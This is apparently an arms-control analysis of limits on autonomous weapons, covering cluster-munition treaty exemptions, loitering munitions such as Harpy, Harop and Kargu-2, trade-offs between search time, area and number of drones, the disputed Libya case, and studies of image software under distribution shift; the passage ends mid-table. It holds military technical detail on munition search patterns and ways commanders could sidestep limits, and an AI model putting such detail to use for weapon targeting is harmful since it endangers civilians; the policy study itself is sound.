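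The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) bans cluster munitions but exempts some munitions that contain submunitions, and the ICRC cites this exemption as a baseline for rules on autonomous weapons. To be exempt, a munition must contain fewer than ten submunitions, and each submunition must weigh more than 4 kilograms, engage only a single target object, and have electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation mechanisms.

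The treaty sets these conditions to avoid "indiscriminate area effects and the risks posed by unexploded submunitions". The Cluster Munition Coalition's *What is a cluster bomb?* stresses that a weapon that meets only four of the five remains banned. A shell with nine submunitions that explode wherever they land would therefore be illegal. The Government of Canada's *Prohibiting Cluster Munitions Act* (2014) includes the same exemption in national law.

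The exemption suits sensor-fuzed artillery shells, which release submunitions that search for armoured vehicles. The ICRC counts sensor-fuzed munitions among the autonomous weapons already in use. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) explains how five such munitions work and assesses each against the treaty.

The 155 BONUS, a Swedish-French shell fired from an ordinary 155 mm gun, carries two submunitions. The shell ejects them between 800 and 2,200 metres above the target area. Each unfolds small wings, spins 15 times a second and falls at 45 metres per second. Its sensors sweep up to 32,000 square metres, equal to a square about 180 metres on each side, in less than four seconds. In the later Mark II version, a laser measures the shape of each object while infrared sensors measure its heat. If both match the target profile, the submunition fires a metal slug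 at the vehicle from up to 200 metres away. If it finds no match, it destroys itself.

This shell combines a very short search window, a small area and at most one attack per submunition. Its two submunitions weigh 6.5 kilograms each and have both required electronic safeguards, so it meets all five conditions, unlike other weapons with similar sensors.

| Munition | Submunitions | Weight of each | Exempt from the ban? |
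|---|---|---|---|
| 155 BONUS shell | 2 | 6.5 kg | Yes |
| SMArt 155 shell (Germany) | 2 | 6–7 kg | Yes |
| RBK-500 SPBE-D bomb (Russia) | 15 | 17.3 kg | No, too many |
| CBU-105 bomb (United States) | 40 | 3.4 kg | No, too many and too light |

The treaty limits the number of submunitions in each carrier. Jenzen-Jones points out that a bomb with ten BONUS submunitions would be illegal, while a Russian rocket with five of the submunitions used in the RBK-500 bomb would be legal. An army may also fire as many exempt shells as it likes. In Iraq in 2003, before the treaty existed, American artillery fired 108 SADARM shells, which released a total of 216 submunitions and destroyed 48 vehicles. These shells meet the treaty's conditions because each carries only two submunitions.

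According to Jenzen-Jones, some observers, including McGrath (2009), regard the limits on number and weight as largely arbitrary, because neither has been shown to prevent indiscriminate effects or reduce the danger from duds. On this view, protection for civilians comes from the electronic safeguards. The US Department of Defense argued in 2008 that eliminating cluster munitions altogether could harm civilians, because armies would use large numbers of ordinary bombs and shells instead.

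Jenzen-Jones adds that a limit per munition may lead armies to fire more munitions for the same result, creating more chances for inaccurate delivery or human error. In April 2003, American aircraft used 16 CBU-105 bombs, carrying a total of 640 submunitions, against Iraqi forces along a four-kilometre ridge near Kirkuk. At nine submunitions per bomb, the aircraft would have needed 72 bombs to deliver the same number.

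This is a fair objection if the army insists on releasing all 640 submunitions. But it might release fewer, and using 72 bombs would give its commanders more opportunities to stop after a mistake. McGrath's point is stronger, since there is no meaningful difference between nine submunitions and ten. Still, an inspector can check a limit of nine by counting, whereas a rule against "too many" would let each army choose its own number.

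The other conditions require safeguards but set no maximum failure rate, and an American airman's claim that the CBU-105 had a "zero dud rate" does not match the evidence from actual use. Jenzen-Jones also reports that older sensor-fuzed submunitions still in service have only a limited ability to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. A submunition can therefore attack a civilian lorry and still meet the condition of engaging a single target object.

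The Convention on Cluster Munitions would do little to limit drone swarms. It covers only submunitions that weigh less than 20 kilograms, and its separate rule on bomblets from aircraft dispensers excludes anything self-propelled. A lorry that launches fifty loitering munitions is probably not a "munition" under the treaty. States that wanted to adapt this precedent would have to count the weapons in the air, regardless of how they were launched.

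### How time, area and number trade off

If states limit only one of duration, area and scale, a commander can often get the same result by increasing another. By the figures in the section on area, one drone searches 90 square kilometres in an hour. Six drones can search the same ground in ten minutes, and ninety in 40 seconds, each inside its own geofence of 1 square kilometre.

The table assumes countryside with five look-alike vehicles per square kilometre and a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a target. It also assumes that errors are independent, that the drones never search the same ground twice and that no real targets are present. Each drone can strike only once.

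| Search | Drones | Time per drone | Total ground searched | Most attacks possible | Expected mistaken attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One very long search | 1 | 10 hours | 900 km² | 1 | 1.0 |
| One long search | 1 | 1 hour | 90 km² | 1 | 1.0 |
| Several short searches | 6 | 10 minutes | 90 km² | 6 | 3.2 |
| Many tiny searches | 90 | 40 seconds | 90 km² | 90 | 4.4 |

The ninety drones would satisfy very strict limits on time and area, but their expected number of mistaken attacks is more than four times that of the single drone in its one-hour search. The single drone can make only one mistaken attack because it explodes on the first vehicle it wrongly matches, whereas a false match in one of the ninety drones' geofences does not stop the other drones.

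The table doesn't account for the more recent information used in the short searches, so it doesn't prove that one long search is safer overall. But a treaty that limited only time and area would give commanders a reason to replace a few long searches with many simultaneous short ones, and nobody can supervise 90 separate attacks in 40 seconds.

A cap on attacks alone has the opposite weakness because it does not limit the area or duration of the search. A drone limited to one attack could still spend ten hours searching 900 square kilometres for something that matches its target profile.

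The limits therefore have to apply together and to the whole operation. For 90 drones, the relevant totals are 90 square kilometres and 90 attacks. Commanders could still adjust the mix of limits to suit the surroundings.

States would also need to define when one operation ends and another begins. Otherwise, a commander could comply with a limit of one drone per operation by launching another every minute and calling each launch a new operation. A sensible rule would treat all launches as part of the same operation until a person has examined the results and reassessed the area.

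## Loitering munitions that search for hours

A ten-hour search is only slightly longer than some armies can already carry out. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) sells a loitering munition called Harop that can stay in the air for nine hours. According to IAI's sales brochure *HAROP* (2025), it can look for targets in a designated area "without prior intelligence".

An ordinary guided missile is of little use until someone has found a target, but a loitering munition can take off first and wait for one to appear. The defence publisher Janes quoted Boaz Levy, an IAI executive, as saying that a smaller model, the Mini Harpy, deals with targets that "'blink' for a few seconds at a time". A radar that transmits only briefly is one such target.

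Users want these weapons to search for a long time over a large area because they don't know when or where a target will appear. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, links this uncertainty to the wider reach of newer autonomous weapons. Limits on duration and area are meant to reduce this uncertainty, so an army that accepts them gives up some of the capability it bought the weapon for.

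### From radar hunters to backpack drones

Work on Harpy, which some analysts call the first loitering munition, began in the 1980s, when air defences were becoming more sophisticated. Harpy works like the radar drone in the earlier examples, and *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023) reports that it can attack without anyone supervising it. Israel Aerospace Industries has sold versions to China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

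IAI unveiled Harop in 2009. Its camera and infrared sensor let an operator watch video, pick a target and call off the attack. From the early 2010s, makers turned to drones that one soldier can carry. American special forces reportedly used one of these, the Switchblade 300, in Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. A recent example is the 8-kilogram Harpax Small, which the arms maker MBDA Italy unveiled in September 2025. It can fly for 25 minutes and has a range of 15 kilometres, according to Janes.

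The smaller drones search for less time, but many of them look for vehicles and people instead of radars. A treaty that only capped searches at one hour would restrict Harpy, which attacks radars, but not the Turkish Kargu-2, which can attack people and flies for 30 minutes.

Makers supplied most of the figures below, many of which Watts and Bode (2023), in *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue (v.1)*, collected.

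| System | Endurance | Range | What it attacks | Maker's account of human approval | What outsiders have found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy (Israel) | 9 hours | 200 km | Radars, by their signals | "Fully autonomous" | Can attack without approval, but nobody has verified how armies use it |
| Harop (Israel) | 9 hours | "Long range" | Air defences, tanks, command posts, supply depots | A person supervises and can abort | Used in combat, in an unverified mode |
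| Mini Harpy (Israel) | 1 to 2 hours | 100 km | Radars and other fixed or moving targets | A person in the loop, or full autonomy as an option | Reportedly autonomous against radars and human-guided when it uses its camera |
| Warmate (Poland) | 1 hour | 30 km | Light armoured vehicles, fortifications, infantry | An operator assesses the target before the strike | One turned up in Libya, but its user is unknown |
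| Kargu-2 (Turkey) | 30 minutes | 10 km | Vehicles, people and other objects | Autonomous mode advertised in 2018, operator control of every strike since 2021 | Its mode of use in Libya is unproven |

Published endurance figures for Mini Harpy and Harpy vary. Mini Harpy's endurance is one hour in IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025), at least 80 minutes on IAI's website and 120 minutes in the Janes report. The difference would matter to an army that relied on the battery as a back-up for a one-hour limit. Palladyne AI repeats the claim that Harpy can fly nine-hour missions, but it also markets the weapon, so its page does not independently confirm the figure. In 2016, Scharre gave Harpy more than two and a half hours, while StrategyPage's *Air Weapons* (2016) gave six hours for the existing model and nine for a new version, Harpy NG.

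Accounts of human control over Harpy also conflict. StrategyPage reported that an operator can guide it to a target using onboard video cameras, but Bode and Watts list it among weapons without video cameras. Without a camera, a remote operator would need another source of information to see who is near the radar.

### How much ground Harpy could search

StrategyPage gives Harpy a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour. At that speed, a nine-hour flight covers 1,665 kilometres. If the drone uses 200 of those kilometres to reach its search area and can detect a radar up to 5 kilometres away on either side, it searches a strip 10 kilometres wide and 1,465 kilometres long. That strip covers 14,650 square kilometres, almost half the area of Belgium.

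The table compares this with one submunition from the BONUS artillery shell.

| Weapon | Width of the strip | Time spent searching | Most ground searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harpy, nine-hour flight | 10 km (assumed) | 7.9 hours | 14,650 km² |
| Harpy, six-hour flight | 10 km (assumed) | 4.9 hours | 9,100 km² |
| A camera-guided drone on the same nine-hour flight | 500 m (assumed) | 7.9 hours | About 730 km² |
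| One BONUS submunition | – | Under 4 seconds | 0.032 km² |

On these assumptions, Harpy searches for about 7,000 times as long as the submunition and covers about 460,000 times as much ground. Harpy's area is an upper estimate for a strip of that width, because a drone usually loiters below its top speed and turns back over ground it has already searched. The width is the least certain input, because a seeker may detect a powerful radar from much further away and hills can hide a nearby one.

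A gunner who fires a BONUS shell can know a good deal about the 0.032 square kilometres it searches for four seconds, but nobody can know as much about an area half the size of Belgium for eight hours. At the rate assumed earlier for a quiet valley, one relevant change every two hours, an assessment has only about a 1% chance of still holding after nine hours. The search area in this example would contain many valleys, so the chance for the whole area would be even lower.

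### Whether a narrow target profile can replace a short window

The best defence of such long searches is that most changes on the ground do not affect what an anti-radar weapon attacks, because buses, tractors and families on foot do not transmit radar signals. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn observed that a child walking down the street will not have a high-powered radar in a backpack. His remark comes from a 2021 news article that Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* reproduces as part of a teaching case.

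This argument is strong. Suppose that only one change in fifty happens close enough to a radar to affect the user's assessment. In the quiet valley, a relevant change would then occur every 100 hours on average instead of every two, and the chance that the assessment holds for nine hours would rise from 1% to 91%. A narrow target profile would provide most of the benefit of a short time window. But this assumes that the user knows what is near each radar and that only military radars can trigger an attack.

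#### Radars near civilians

IAI advertises that an army can launch Harpy "without prior intelligence on the target's location". A user who launches it without that intelligence cannot know who lives beside the target. Suppose the enemy could set up a mobile radar at any of ten sites, three of them next to occupied houses. Even with a perfect target profile, the user would not know which site the drone will hit, and so could not weigh the civilian harm against the military advantage.

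Some radars are valuable enough to justify a strike even if civilians are nearby, but their value can change during a long search. If an air force wants a radar destroyed so that its bombers can pass safely at noon, destroying it at six in the evening may gain much less, though the danger to civilians nearby is the same.

The user could draw no-strike areas around villages, but a passive radar seeker makes them harder to enforce. It measures the direction of a signal but not the distance to its source, so the drone has to estimate the distance by taking bearings from several points along its route. At 20 kilometres, an error of one degree in a bearing shifts the estimated position sideways by about 350 metres. The error shrinks as the drone approaches, so the drone should check the position again before it dives. If the radar transmits for only a few seconds, the drone may not have time to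 do this.

#### Radars that civilians also use

Airports, weather services and merchant ships all use radar, so the drone's software has to tell these radars from those of air defences by comparing features such as the frequency, length and rhythm of the pulses. IAI's *HARPY* (2025) advertises a seeker with "wide RF coverage", meaning that it can detect many radio frequencies. The user decides which signals should trigger an attack, so wide coverage does not by itself make the weapon indiscriminate. How narrow the target profile is therefore depends on the user's choices as well as the design.

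A signal that only missile-guidance radars send makes a good target profile, but a ship's navigation radar makes a poor one because a warship and a fishing vessel may carry the same model. An airport radar that also supplies data to an air force might be a military objective because of its use, but it is not one by nature, so the ICRC's proposals would rule it out as a target for an autonomous weapon. Destroying it could also endanger airliners.

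#### Radars that switch off

Crews often switch their radars off because the signal gives away their position. If this happens during an attack, Harpy can break off and resume its search. So can Chien Hsiang, a Taiwanese anti-radar drone that Watts and Bode describe as a close copy of Harpy, although its makers call the resemblance coincidental. Watts and Bode also report that Chien Hsiang can keep circling for more than 500 kilometres in case the radar comes back on, which would take about two hours and forty minutes at Harpy's top speed.

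When a radar stops transmitting, it is safer for the munition to break off its attack than to dive on the place where the radar last transmitted. But the munition then starts waiting again while the user's assessment gets older, and the radar would still match the target profile if its crew had moved it to a village in the meantime.

If Harpy NG cannot find its intended target, its user can have it attack a secondary target or crash in a designated area. An attack on a secondary target at the end of the flight would happen when the information from launch is oldest. The narrow profile gives no protection if that target is a building at fixed coordinates. Having it crash at sea or in an area confirmed to be empty would be safer.

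Given these cases, the argument for anti-radar munitions is still strong at sea or in a desert, when they target a signal that only air defences send. In an inhabited area, a narrow target profile still reduces attacks on the wrong objects, but someone has to check what surrounds the radar. The argument does not cover Kargu-2 or other drones that recognise people and vehicles from images. Kallenborn himself drew this contrast, warning that image-recognition software might mistake the child for a soldier.

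### What Bode and Watts found

Bode and Watts examined whether loitering munitions have weakened human control over individual attacks. They catalogued 24 models from ten places of manufacture, including eight from Israel and four from the United States. At least 16 states had acquired one or more of these models. For the catalogue, they used public material such as brochures, government releases, news reports and social media. They then looked more closely at the wars in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine.

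They chose the 24 to include established and newer makers, as well as weapons used in combat and some that never entered service. The sample therefore does not show how common a given feature is among all loitering munitions. They did not watch tests or use the weapons, and they caution that makers may exaggerate autonomy to attract buyers and play it down before the United Nations.

| Feature | Models out of 24 |
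|---|---|
| Some automated or autonomous navigation | 24 |
| Advertised for use in populated, urban areas | 18 |
| Can carry a fragmentation warhead for use against people | 14 |
| Advertised or described as having target-recognition software | At least 8 |
| Mainly intended to attack radars | 3 |

Most makers advertised that a person approves each strike. But Bode and Watts argue that many models have a latent ability to find and attack targets on their own, and that a stressed operator may approve whatever the software suggests. They think this could make human control "more nominal than meaningful". Bode and Watts (2023) added in a post for the ICRC's blog that these weapons set problematic precedents for human control.

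There is good evidence that manufacturers moved towards designing loitering munitions for attacking people and fighting in towns, but weaker evidence that these weapons have a latent ability to attack without an operator. Navigation software does not choose targets, and neither does software that follows a vehicle after an operator has selected it. The eight models said to have target recognition are more relevant, but the study could not verify those claims. Public sources mentioned artificial intelligence for only two models, the Kargu-2 and the Russian Lancet-3.

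Bode and Watts also compare loitering munitions with explosive weapons that have wide-area effects. The comparison is fair about what the user knows at launch. The anti-personnel and anti-armour models in their catalogue have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A circle with a radius of 50 kilometres covers about 7,900 square kilometres, and the user may not know at launch where in it the strike will happen. An inaccurate rocket creates similar uncertainty. The comparison is less fair about where the harm is likely to fall, because such a rocket can land on an empty pavement as easily as on a tank, while a drone that works properly strikes only something that matches its target profile.

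The publication recommends limits on duration and area, and bans on machine learning in targeting and on autonomous attacks in populated areas. It also recommends that states keep a person directly assessing each strike. If they did, a long flight would matter much less, because someone would look at the target just before the attack. Article 36, which campaigns for new rules, collaborated on the publication, so the recommendations don't come from a neutral party. But the catalogue is public and open to corrections.

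### What happened in Libya

The best-known claim that a loitering munition hunted people by itself comes from Libya's civil war. On 27 March 2020, Libya's prime minister announced an offensive against forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar. Turkey supplied the government with advanced weapons.

A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya described the fighting to the Security Council in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel wrote that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating fighters. It said the autonomous weapons were programmed so that they could attack without a data link to an operator.

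Many news outlets took this to mean that a machine had chosen to kill people for the first time. Article 36 saw a "clear indication" that weapons in urgent need of regulation were coming into use. The panel's text proves less than that:

- The word "or" leaves open whether remotely piloted drones or autonomous weapons attacked the convoys.
- A weapon that can attack without a link may still have had one, with an operator choosing the targets.
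- The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) points out that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. The panel did mention "significant casualties", but the sentence appears to refer to the enemy's Pantsir air-defence systems.
- Howitzers and rocket launchers were firing in the same offensive. Jack McDonald, a war-studies lecturer, noted that this makes it harder to attribute casualties to any one weapon.

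STM, the Turkish company that makes Kargu-2, denied that the drone had attacked autonomously in Libya, as reported in Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*. STM's chief executive said the drone cannot select and attack a target unless an operator pushes a button. But in 2018 STM had advertised "both autonomous and manual modes", and after the panel's report it said the drone used autonomy only for navigation. Bode and Watts think STM probably changed its language rather than the technology. That seems likely, and it makes the denial less convincing, though it doesn't prove that anyone used the autonomous mode.

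Outside observers may never be able to tell from footage whether a Kargu-2 was operating autonomously. Kallenborn noted that the drone looks exactly the same under manual control. Investigators would need its software settings, its flight log or testimony from the crew.

Even if the most alarming reading is correct, a time limit would have done little, because Kargu-2 can fly for only 30 minutes and 10 kilometres. The main concern would be that it attacked retreating fighters, some of whom might have been wounded or trying to surrender. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would cover such an attack, however short the search.

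The panel's account also shows a weakness in the anti-radar defence. Some Pantsir crews used their optical sensors passively to avoid jamming, but the government's forces still destroyed their systems. A weapon that homes only on radar signals cannot find a crew that has stopped transmitting. An army that expects this will want drones that identify the vehicle from camera images, which broadens the target profile.

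### Searching for a target and homing in on one

Reports of "autonomous drones" in Ukraine can refer to different kinds of weapons. With one kind, the drone searches an area and its software picks a target. With another, an operator sees a truck on video and selects it, and the software guides the drone through the last part of the dive, which is useful if the enemy jams the link near the target. At 200 kilometres per hour, the last kilometre takes 18 seconds. The second kind is not an autonomous weapon under the definition used here, because a person has chosen the target.

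If the truck an operator approved as a target drives behind a building and a similar one comes out, the tracking software may follow the wrong vehicle, changing the target without anyone's approval. A drone that had to break off if it lost the original truck would reduce this risk but miss more often.

A drone may fly for hours with no search window. Russia has widely used the Iranian Shahed-136 in Ukraine, and analysts at the time described it as flying to stored coordinates to hit fixed targets. Bode and Watts left it out of their catalogue, partly because they were unsure that it was a loitering munition. The information about such a drone's target can still go out of date during the flight.

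Public statements rarely make these differences clear. In October 2022, Yaroslav Honchar, a Ukrainian lieutenant colonel, said that Ukraine "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". He could have meant that drones chose their own targets, or that they flew to targets people had chosen. A few months later, officials at AeroVironment, the American maker of Switchblade, were describing capability rather than actual use when they said that the technology for a fully autonomous mission "pretty much exists".

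In 2026, KCLU reported remote human control in Ukraine and Gaza, which suggests that a person usually chooses the target there. But the report cannot rule out autonomous searches by particular units, as Anews implies in its caution about the public record.

Makers offer both autonomous loitering munitions and ones that keep a person in the loop. In October 2025, IAI was advertising Harpy as "fire and forget" and Harop with a person in the loop. Its brochure for Mini Harpy lists both "automatic search and engagement" of all types of targets and "Man in the Loop". These features can be compatible if the drone finds the target and an operator approves the strike, but buyers could also choose full autonomy. A rule based on the model's name would not distinguish between these uses, so states would have to regulate the mode in which an army uses the drone.

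### What a short window would cost

The military objection to short search windows is that a drone will probably miss a target that appears only briefly. Suppose an enemy radar transmits for a few seconds at random times, on average once every three hours. A drone allowed to search for ten minutes has about a 5% chance of being there when the radar comes on, compared with 95% for a drone allowed to search for nine hours. The army would need 54 ten-minute drones, sent one after another, to match the nine-hour drone. But a longer search also makes the user's assessment less likely to hold.

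The objection is weaker than these figures suggest, because an air force also benefits if the crews keep their radars switched off. IAI advertises that Harpy creates "a safe corridor inside enemy airspace". A limit on the search window would still let the drone stay in the air for nine hours, and a crew that sees it overhead may not know whether the drone currently has permission to strike. The limit would therefore keep some of this effect, though the effect would fade if the enemy learned when the drone could attack.

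#### Renewing approval

A rule could require someone to renew the drone's permission to strike at fixed intervals, instead of requiring the flight to end. The person would review new information about the area and send a short message. If no message arrived, the drone would keep flying but could not attack. The table is based on one relevant change every two hours, and its count of approvals includes the one at launch.

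| Interval between approvals | Approvals in nine hours | Chance the assessment still holds at the end of each interval | Approvals per hour for 20 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 90 | 95% | 200 |
| 30 minutes | 18 | 78% | 40 |
| 1 hour | 9 | 61% | 20 |
| No renewal | 1 | 1% | None after launch |

An operator supervising one drone could give an approval every six minutes, though this would be tiring. With twenty drones, the operator would have to make a decision every 18 seconds and would probably stop checking each one properly. Longer intervals are easier to manage but leave more time for the situation to change between approvals.

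Before renewing the time limit, the user also needs new information about what is happening on the ground, because otherwise the search continues on the old assessment. If Harpy has no camera, another drone or a satellite has to provide that information.

Jamming is a smaller problem for renewing a drone's permission to attack than for remote control. A renewal message can be short, and the drone needs to receive only one per interval, whereas an operator who steers by video needs a steady link. In an area with constant jamming, however, the permission would lapse and the drone could no longer attack. Immunity to satellite-navigation jamming helps a drone know its position but does not help it receive an operator's message, although IAI presents Harop's immunity as an answer to communication problems.

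Approving each strike would give better protection than renewing permission to search, because the person would see the actual target. Harop can fly for nine hours and still let an operator approve each strike, at least while the link works. This is harder when a radar transmits for only a few seconds, because the signal may have gone by the time the operator has looked at the screen. A drone with both a radar seeker and a camera, such as Mini Harpy, could use the signal to find the place and the camera to show the operator what is there. The camera could still show the radar after it stops transmitting, because its crew needs time to drive away.

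#### Smaller boxes and narrower profiles

Where a communications link is unlikely to work, the user can still limit where the drone may attack. Mobile radars need suitable ground, so an army might identify five likely sites and allow strikes only within a box of 4 square kilometres around each. The drone could still wait for hours, but the user would have to assess 20 square kilometres instead of 14,650. However, a radar at a sixth site would be safe, and the army would have to study the ground beforehand, so it would lose the advantage of launching without intelligence.

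The user could also narrow the profile to one type of missile-guidance radar. This would exclude ships and airports, but an enemy could then change the radar's signal. Requiring the camera to confirm the radar's shape would make a false match less likely, but image recognition is also uncertain and might fail at night or in fog.

These measures help more in some places than in others. On the open sea, a narrow target profile may justify a search of several hours even without a communications link. Near a town, even if the search area were small, the user still could not see a bus that stopped beside the radar after launch. An army that could not renew its approval there during the search would have to shorten the search or use a weapon that a person guides to the target.

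## Whether short missions and small areas keep conditions stable

Limits on duration and area assume that, during a short mission in a small area, conditions will stay close enough to those the user assessed for the user to foresee the weapon's effects. For example, shortening a search near a town protects the passengers on a stopped bus only if little is likely to change before the search ends.

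The ICRC was cautious about this idea two years before it recommended the limits. In a working paper for the GGE in August 2019, it wrote that limits on a system's task, surroundings, timeframe and area "can render the consequences of using such a system more predictable", but later said only that they might reduce unpredictability "to some extent". The ICRC ended the paper by doubting that armies could use autonomous weapons lawfully "in all but the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

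In the longer report behind the paper, the ICRC argued that a short operation in a small area exposes a system to less variation in its surroundings. This is plausible, but the ICRC offered no measurements, and the argument covers only changes after launch. How much a limit helps depends on how fast conditions change and on how much the user had misjudged before launch.

### How fast conditions change

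The speeds in this table are rough estimates.

| Change | How fast it happens | Does a five-minute window exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nightfall | About half an hour, at a predictable time | Yes |
| Fog, rain or snow | Minutes to hours | Mostly |
| Smoke or dust from fighting | Seconds | No |
| A family moves into a house | Hours or days | Yes |
| A car drives up to the target | About a minute for each kilometre | No |
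| The enemy sets up a decoy | Minutes to hours | Only if it was not there at launch |
| People flee from a strike or come to help | Seconds to minutes | No |

Weather and light are the easiest conditions to plan for. An army knows when the sun will set, and a forecast for the next five minutes is usually accurate. Smoke from a burning vehicle is harder to plan for because it can cover a street within seconds.

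Civilians' positions change faster than the weather. In five minutes, a car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers 4.2 kilometres and a person on foot covers about 400 metres. A short mission rules out slow changes, such as a family moving house, but a delivery van can still pull up beside a targeted radar.

Decoys are a problem for time limits because the enemy chooses when to use them. A crew that needs an hour to put up a dummy launcher cannot do so during a five-minute search, but it can put one up the day before. It could also leave a transmitter in place and switch it on in a second when it hears the drone.

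The weapon itself causes the fastest changes. Suppose two drones have a five-minute window to attack two army trucks parked 40 metres apart. The first truck explodes, and people who live 200 metres away run towards it at 3 metres per second to pull out the wounded, arriving after 67 seconds. If the second drone strikes five seconds after the first, nobody has reached the trucks yet. If it strikes two minutes later, still within the window, it may kill the rescuers, as well as wounded soldiers whom the law protects.

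A cap of one attack can rule this out, as can a rule that the second drone must wait until a person has looked at the scene again, but a time limit that allows a second strike cannot.

### Why a small area can go out of date faster

Making the area smaller reduces the number of surprises, but less than proportionally. The number of vehicles already inside depends on how much ground the area covers, but others drive in, and their number depends on the length of the boundary, which shrinks more slowly than the area.

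Suppose there are five vehicles per square kilometre, and one more drives in across each kilometre of boundary every ten minutes. A square with sides of 10 kilometres contains 500 vehicles at launch, and 40 more arrive in ten minutes. A square with sides of 1 kilometre contains five, and four more arrive in the same time. The small square has fewer arrivals, but they amount to 80% of the vehicles the user assessed, compared with 8% in the large square.

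The user can account for people entering the area by watching its surroundings as well. Spotting every car that could reach a 1-kilometre square within five minutes at 50 kilometres per hour would mean watching everything within 4.2 kilometres of it, an area of about 70 square kilometres. For a 40-second window, the area is about 4 square kilometres. Limits on area and duration therefore work much better together than separately. If the geofence is small but the search window is long, other people can enter after the search begins, even if the user knew the area well at the start.

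### Errors already present at launch

In the earlier model of how quickly an assessment goes out of date, the assessment was correct at first. In practice it may be wrong from the start, because a surveillance drone cannot see through a roof, an analyst may mistake a water tank for a fuel tank, and the radar may be a dummy.

Let p₀ be the chance that the assessment is already wrong at launch, and λ the rate of changes that would overturn it. For the assessment to be right after T hours, it must have been right at the start, which has a probability of 1 − p₀, and nothing must have overturned it since, which has a probability of e^(−λT). If the two are independent, the chance that it is wrong by time T is

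1 − (1 − p₀)e^(−λT)

As T shrinks to zero, this falls to p₀ and no further. The table again assumes one overturning change every two hours.

| Time since assessment | No error at launch | 5% chance of error at launch | 50% chance of error at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 0% | 5% | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 4% | 9% | 52% |
| 30 minutes | 22% | 26% | 61% |
| 1 hour | 39% | 42% | 70% |
| 6 hours | 95% | 95% | 98% |

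The 50% column could apply to an army that knows half of the enemy's apparent radars are decoys. Cutting the search from an hour to five minutes lowers the chance of being wrong from 70% to 52%, but no time limit, however short, can bring it below 50%. In the 5% column, the same cut lowers the chance from 42% to 9%.

The starting error can also be expressed as elapsed time. An assessment with a 5% chance of being wrong at launch is as unreliable as one that was certain to be correct six minutes earlier. For a 50% chance, the equivalent time is 83 minutes. In general, it is −ln(1 − p₀)/λ. Once the search window is much shorter than the equivalent time, shortening it further does little to reduce the chance of error.

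A strict limit on the age of the assessment could increase the chance of error. Suppose the commander could spend ten minutes checking the suspected decoy with a heat sensor, which would cut the starting error from 50% to 10%. If the drone then searched for five minutes, the rest of the assessment would be 15 minutes old, but the chance of being wrong would be only 21%. Under a ten-minute limit, the commander would have to survey the whole area again after the check, and might prefer to skip it and launch with a 52% chance of being wrong.

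A drone that hits a wooden decoy radar in an empty field only wastes its warhead. If the decoy is next to a house, the strike also endangers the family inside. The user would have accepted some risk to them in order to destroy a real radar, but destroying a decoy brings no military gain.

### How software copes with new places and later years

A weapon may make errors from the start if its developers trained its software on images from elsewhere. Researchers have measured this effect mostly on civilian tasks. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of tests of how models perform on data unlike their training data, includes one in which a model sorts satellite images into 62 types of land or building use, such as shopping malls and road bridges. According to *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), the training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the main test images from 2016 to 2018. Researchers can also compare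 accuracy by region, and it is generally lowest in Africa, which supplied fewer training images than any region except Oceania.

In its worst region, the model classified 32.3% of the later images correctly. A comparison model that had also trained on images like those in the test scored 48.6%, so the difficulty of the images alone does not explain the low score. Three training methods designed to cope with such shifts scored between 30.0% and 31.7%, slightly worse than ordinary training. *WILDS* also found that the gap between regions appeared only when the test images also came from later years. Testing a weapon's software in a new region and separately in a new year could therefore miss a weakness that appears only when both change.

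Time alone had a smaller effect. *Wild-Time* (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) trained models on satellite images from 2002 to 2015 and tested them on images from 2016 and 2017. Accuracy averaged 58.1% on held-out images from the training years and 54.1% on the later images, although it fell to 46% in the worst test year. The paper also compared 13 training methods across several kinds of data, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

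These models labelled buildings seen from space, so their percentages are a poor guide to how often a drone would mistake a tractor for a tank. The more recent *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (Fang, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the military task, because it studies software that finds vehicles in aerial photographs. The team, which included researchers from the US Army's research laboratory, used generative AI to make artificial labelled images resembling the new place where the detector would be used, then trained the detector on those as well. Depending on the places involved, this improved a standard accuracy score by 4% to 23% over training only on images from the original place.

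The improvement shows that a detector trained in one place can perform noticeably below its potential in another. It also suggests an advantage of small areas, because an army can collect images of one valley and test or adapt its software there before launch, which it could hardly do for half a country. But a region's size is not a good guide to how varied it is. *OT on the Map* (2026) compares satellite images by country rather than by continent because places on the same continent can differ so much.

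### Whether software gets worse during a mission

A model that has stopped learning will normally give the same answer to exactly the same image in the sixth hour of a mission as in the first minute. The slow loss of accuracy that Yao and colleagues measured is negligible over so short a period. Even if a model lost all four percentage points in a single year, it would lose about 0.003 points in six hours. Most of the accuracy lost to outdated training data is already gone by launch day, so that loss belongs in p₀, which a limit on mission length cannot reduce.

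The scene can change within hours, and some changes are large enough to confuse the software. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) tested this with a drone simulator. They collected overhead images of a simulated city in clear weather, rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. They trained six models to detect pedestrians, vehicles, vegetation and construction, each on 1,000 images of a different one of these conditions. They then tested the models on images that could combine several kinds of bad weather.

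Precision is the share of a model's detections that are correct, and recall is the share of the real objects it finds. The F1 score combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score.

| Test images | Precision, clear-weather model | Recall, clear-weather model | F1, clear-weather model | F1, snow model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weather as in training | 0.75 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
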